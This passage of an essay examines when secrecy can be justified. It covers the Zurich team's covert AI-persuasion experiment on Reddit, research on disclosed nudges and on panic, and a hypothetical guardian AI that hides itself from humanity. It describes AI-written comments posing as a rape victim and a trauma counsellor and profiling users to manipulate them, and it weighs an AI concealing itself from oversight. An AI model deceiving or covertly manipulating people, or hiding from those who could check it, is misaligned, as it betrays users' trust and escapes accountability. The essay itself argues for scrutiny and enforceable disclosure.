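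In the end the guardians fake their own destruction, sacrificing some of their agents so that Darell believes he has caught them all. People who think the guardians are gone will neither rely on them nor fight them, so someone who later uncovered the trick couldn't tell from it alone which reason had mattered more.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview told its members that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on them. People use this Reddit forum to post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers wanted to know how well large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could change people's minds. According to Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, they posted AI-generated replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March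 2025. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that they posted more than 1,700 comments in total, and that the forum had over 3.8 million members.

On some of the accounts, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* adds that a separate AI searched members' past posts for clues to their age, race, gender, location and politics, to make the replies more persuasive. The researchers checked each comment by hand and said they did so to prevent harm.

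Their reason for secrecy was effect-dependent. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they said that disclosing the use of AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". This is plausible, because a member who knew that a machine had written a reply might discount it or search it for tricks, even if she approved of the experiment.

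But the forum's rules already banned AI-generated comments, so the researchers could tell that the community would object. They admitted breaking the rules, apologised, and argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. Their effect-dependent reason also doesn't explain why they hid the experiment from the moderators. A moderator could have known about the study without affecting whether members changed their minds, which was what the researchers were measuring, just as a head teacher can know the time of a fire drill. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the team is happy to help researchers who approach it beforehand. A reader commenting under the article suspected that the moderators would have refused this request. Nobody has shown that the researchers kept quiet because they expected a refusal, but that would explain why they didn't tell the moderators.

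The invented identities also need a separate justification, because hiding that a machine wrote a comment doesn't require presenting its author as a rape survivor.

The researchers could also have studied the subject less secretly. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed. Such a test may show less about live arguments, but then the researchers needed to explain what it would have missed and why learning that justified deceiving people.

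The moderators' announcement drew about 1,500 comments, some of them about trust. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics Fiesler had seen. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell laboratory, asked whether members would keep trusting that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. People who comment on a scandal are not a random sample of the forum's 3.8 million members, so we can't tell from the outcry how many of them minded. The rule against AI comments is better evidence of an objection, because the community had adopted it before the outcry.

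According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission investigated and gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It said it had no power to block publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate anyway because the findings were important and the risks, "e.g. trauma etc.", were minimal. That reasoning covers the harm members might suffer but leaves out their complaint that the researchers had manipulated them without asking, which doesn't depend on whether anyone was traumatised. BGR reports that the researchers later agreed not to publish and that the university promised stricter reviews.

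### Why forecasts about effects deserve suspicion

The Zurich researchers decided for themselves that disclosure would ruin their experiment, and they badly wanted to run it. Anyone who keeps a policy secret because disclosure would stop it from working is in a similar position. She makes that prediction herself, benefits if others accept it, and prevents it from being tested by keeping the policy secret.

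Most forecasts can be checked by waiting. A forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow will find out tomorrow whether she was right. But suppose a secret guardian predicts that people would become careless if they knew about it. It sees careful people every day, but it would see them even if its prediction were false.

Leaks are a poor substitute for a test, because people who discover a secret policy by accident learn about the policy and the deception together. Michaelsen describes experiments in which people who learned about a default afterwards thought worse of whoever had set it, and others in which telling people beforehand did not have this effect. If a leak causes an uproar, people may be reacting to the deception rather than the policy, but the secret-keeper can still take the uproar as proof that she was right to hide the policy.

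Some forecasts about effects are obviously true, such as the forecast that announcing a fire drill will spoil it. But in two fields where officials and scholars relied on forecasts about effects, researchers checked them and found them exaggerated.

### Defaults that people know about

In 2011, a report by Britain's House of Lords considered whether governments should tell people directly that they are nudging them. It concluded that telling them would be ethically preferable, but that it was enough if a perceptive person could spot the nudge, especially since fuller openness "might limit the effectiveness of the intervention". The report accepted less openness partly because of a prediction that hardly anyone had tested.

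Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, in *Warning* (2015), tested it on more than 750 people, all Carnegie Mellon graduates or readers of The New York Times. Participants filled in an imaginary advance directive, a form that tells doctors how to treat someone who is too ill to speak. For each of five treatments, such as dialysis or a feeding tube, they could accept it to prolong life, decline it for comfort, or leave the decision to someone else. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a form with either the life-prolonging or the comfort answers already ticked. They told half the participants about these defaults before they filled in the form and the other half only afterwards.

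Among unwarned people, an average of 46.9% chose comfort when it was the default and 30.2% when the default was to prolong life, a gap of 17 points. Among warned people, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of 10 points. When the researchers explained the defaults to the unwarned group and let them choose again on a blank form, a gap of 11 points remained.

The warning removed about two-fifths of the default's influence, so the House of Lords was partly right. But people who were warned left fewer decisions to someone else, about 22% compared with more than 28%, so if anything they became less passive. The participants were unusually well educated and nobody's treatment was at stake, so it is risky to apply the exact figures to anyone else.

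*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), the best recent summary, finds even less of a problem. It combined 117 comparisons from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Judged by what people chose, disclosed nudges worked slightly better than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.23.

Even this small advantage may not be real. Two corrections for missing or unreliable studies reduce it to about zero, while another raises it to 0.40. It also disappears when Bruns and colleagues look only at studies that included a group without any nudge. Some of the disclosure messages asked participants to help the researchers, so people may have been responding to that request. The safest conclusion is that disclosure neither strengthened nor weakened these nudges much.

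About 88% of the comparisons involved defaults, and only two studies took place in the field with real consequences, so we can't predict from this evidence what would happen if people learned of a guardian. It does show that intelligent people with no particular wish to deceive anyone were too confident that a policy needed secrecy.

### Officials who feared panic

Officials sometimes withhold warnings of a disaster because they expect people to panic. This reason is effect-dependent, because people can panic without objecting to the evacuation plan. *Tsunami Risk Communication* (Lanard and Sandman, 2005) discusses how fear of causing panic contributed to the failure to warn people about the tsunami of December 2004. A few days after it struck, thousands of people on the coast fled to higher ground following warnings that aftershocks might cause another. When no wave came, the media reported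 that they had panicked.

But people should go uphill when they hear a tsunami warning. Lanard and Sandman argue that officials and journalists often mistake caution for panic, and that real panic is rare in natural disasters. If officials count any rapid movement as panic, their forecast of panic will seem to come true whenever a warning works.

Mileti and Peek (2000) reviewed research on warnings about nuclear power plants and rejected several popular beliefs about how the public reacts. They found that whether people protect themselves depends on what a warning tells them and how it reaches them. A forecast that "people would react badly if they knew" is therefore incomplete without an account of how they would find out. Karl (2023), in *Debunking the Panic Myth and What It Means for NEO Communication Strategies*, applies the research to an approaching asteroid. Studies of past disasters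 suggest that scientific papers and films are largely wrong to assume that the news would cause chaos and civil unrest.

Officials also have something to gain from expecting panic. The encyclopedia article *Elite panic* summarises an argument by the researchers Clarke and Chess that policymakers keep planning for panic despite overwhelming evidence that it is rare. The expectation gives their institutions a reason to withhold information and gather authority. Officials may still expect panic sincerely, but their sincerity is no reason to trust the forecast.

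The panic research counts directly against a guardian's case for hiding an approaching asteroid to keep people calm. It counts much less against the case for deflecting the asteroid and then hiding the guardian itself, because the worry there is that people will feel too safe. The evidence about drivers and HIV-prevention drugs is more relevant to that worry.

### A procedure for checking a secret

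Suppose a railway company has a night team that rechecks every stretch of track its inspectors have passed. The company hides the team from the inspectors because it expects them to become sloppy if they know that someone will catch their mistakes. It could check this reason as follows:

1. It writes down the effect it predicts. Inspectors now miss 2% of faults, and the company predicts that they will miss at least 4% if they learn about the night team.
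2. It tells a small group. It draws ten of its hundred depots by lot, tells the inspectors there, and compares their work with everyone else's. If the news would spread too quickly, it can study another railway where inspectors already know about rechecks.
3. It asks the inspectors who now know whether they mind the rechecks, and separately whether they mind that the company hid them. Someone other than their manager should ask.
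4. Before it settles on secrecy, it tries less secret means. For example, it could tell everyone about the night team and send each inspector a list of the faults he missed.

Writing the prediction down stops the company from moving the target later, as officials do when they call an orderly walk uphill a panic.

The inspectors' answers help to interpret the test. Suppose the company tells 200 inspectors about the rechecks, and the share of faults they miss rises from 2% to 3%. The rise could reflect mild carelessness across the group. But if the 150 who approve of the rechecks still miss 2% while the 50 who object now miss 6%, the whole increase comes from people who dislike the policy, perhaps because they have stopped making an effort for an employer that spied on them. In that case, the company's reason for secrecy was mostly objection-dependent, although the company thought it was effect-dependent.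 If the approving inspectors had become just as careless, the company's original reason would have been right.

This comparison is only suggestive, since inspectors who approve of rechecks may be more conscientious to begin with. The company should also compare each group with inspectors of the same kind at depots that haven't heard the news.

Correctly predicting that disclosure would make inspectors careless doesn't settle whether the secret is acceptable. If all 200 inspectors became careless after learning about the night team and were furious that it had been hidden, the company would have a real effect-dependent reason for secrecy and an objection to answer. It might still hide the team from new recruits to prevent a derailment, but it couldn't claim that nobody would mind.

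The Zurich researchers could have done most of this. They could have recruited volunteers, told a random half which replies came from a machine, and measured how much knowing this changed their reactions. They could also have asked the moderators to post a notice saying some replies that winter might be machine-written, which would have been close to authorized deception. The notice might have made members suspicious of every reply, but the researchers could have measured that too.

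### Which steps a guardian could carry out

A guardian could easily write down its forecast, for example that deaths from climbing would double within ten years if it announced itself. But nobody else would see the forecast, so nobody could complain if the guardian later changed the figure, or counted every climb without a rope as a disaster even though it had caught everyone who fell.

Telling a small group is much harder. A thousand people who had proof of the guardian would show it to their families, and the news would soon spread well beyond the test group. If they had no proof, other people would think they were deluded, and it would be cruel to put them in that position for the sake of an experiment.

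A test on a small group would also measure some effects poorly. A climber's caution depends mainly on her own beliefs, so a test on a thousand climbers could measure it fairly well. An engineer's sense that her work matters may depend on her colleagues too. If she alone knew the truth, their enthusiasm might keep up her own, or she might feel lonelier than she would if everyone knew.

Comparable cases are easier to find. The guardian could help a human agency build an asteroid defence, let the agency announce it, and watch whether people changed their habits. It would then have to guess how much more strongly people would react to something that prevented every kind of catastrophe. A superintelligence might guess very well, perhaps even without a test. But the people affected would have to trust its prediction, and they wouldn't hear that prediction while the guardian stayed hidden.

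It could also use an ordinary opinion poll to ask people whether they would mind a protector hiding from them. But their answers might not match how they would feel after living through it, as Martin and Katz's placebo experiment suggested.

The guardian could try being less secretive, for example by announcing that it exists and hiding only its rules. But if this turned out badly, it couldn't restore the secrecy unless it staged something like the fake destruction in Asimov's novel. The railway could, because it can always hire new inspectors who have never heard of the night team.

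This gives the guardian a respectable argument for starting with secrecy, since it can reveal itself later but can't return to secrecy once it has. The argument will be just as good every year, though, because continued secrecy produces hardly any evidence that could justify ending it. The flood engineer could spend her thirty years in ignorance without the guardian ever deciding that she should. To prevent this, the guardian would have to commit, before hiding, to a date or condition for revealing itself, and someone else would have to know about the commitment and be able to enforce it.

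### Anthropic's wording on undisclosed influence

Anthropic publishes a document, *Claude's constitution*, describing the character and conduct it wants its AI model Claude to have. The January 2026 version states that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

Either kind of reason could make disclosure uncomfortable, so discomfort alone doesn't show which kind Claude has. Suppose a pupil who is afraid of mathematics asks Claude for practice, and Claude begins with problems well below her level to build her confidence. Telling her this at the start would spoil the effect, even if she approved of the method. Now suppose Claude sells a customer an expensive coat by playing on her fear of looking poor. Telling her would ruin the sale because she would be angry.

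The disclosure test comes closer to separating the two reasons if it includes disclosing later. Claude could tell the pupil at the end of term how it had chosen her first problems, and she would probably laugh, whereas the customer would be angry whenever she found out. Once a secret has produced its benefit, disclosing it can no longer spoil that benefit, so any remaining awkwardness has to come from an objection. This doesn't help when the benefit lasts only as long as the secret does, as with a whole population's feeling of control over its destiny.

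Anthropic says only that something has *probably* gone wrong, so discomfort is evidence of a problem but doesn't prove one, which leaves room for harmless surprises. But it also leaves Claude to judge its own reasons, and an AI sincerely convinced that people were better off not knowing might find nothing uncomfortable about its secret.

In the same document, Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. It thinks clear rules make the most sense when mistakes would be very serious, when an individual's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. A mistake about whether to hide a guardian from everyone on Earth would be very serious, and nobody outside could tell how reliable the guardian's judgment was. By Anthropic's criteria, that decision needs a rule that other people can check, and the guardian's comfort with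 its own secret is not such a rule.
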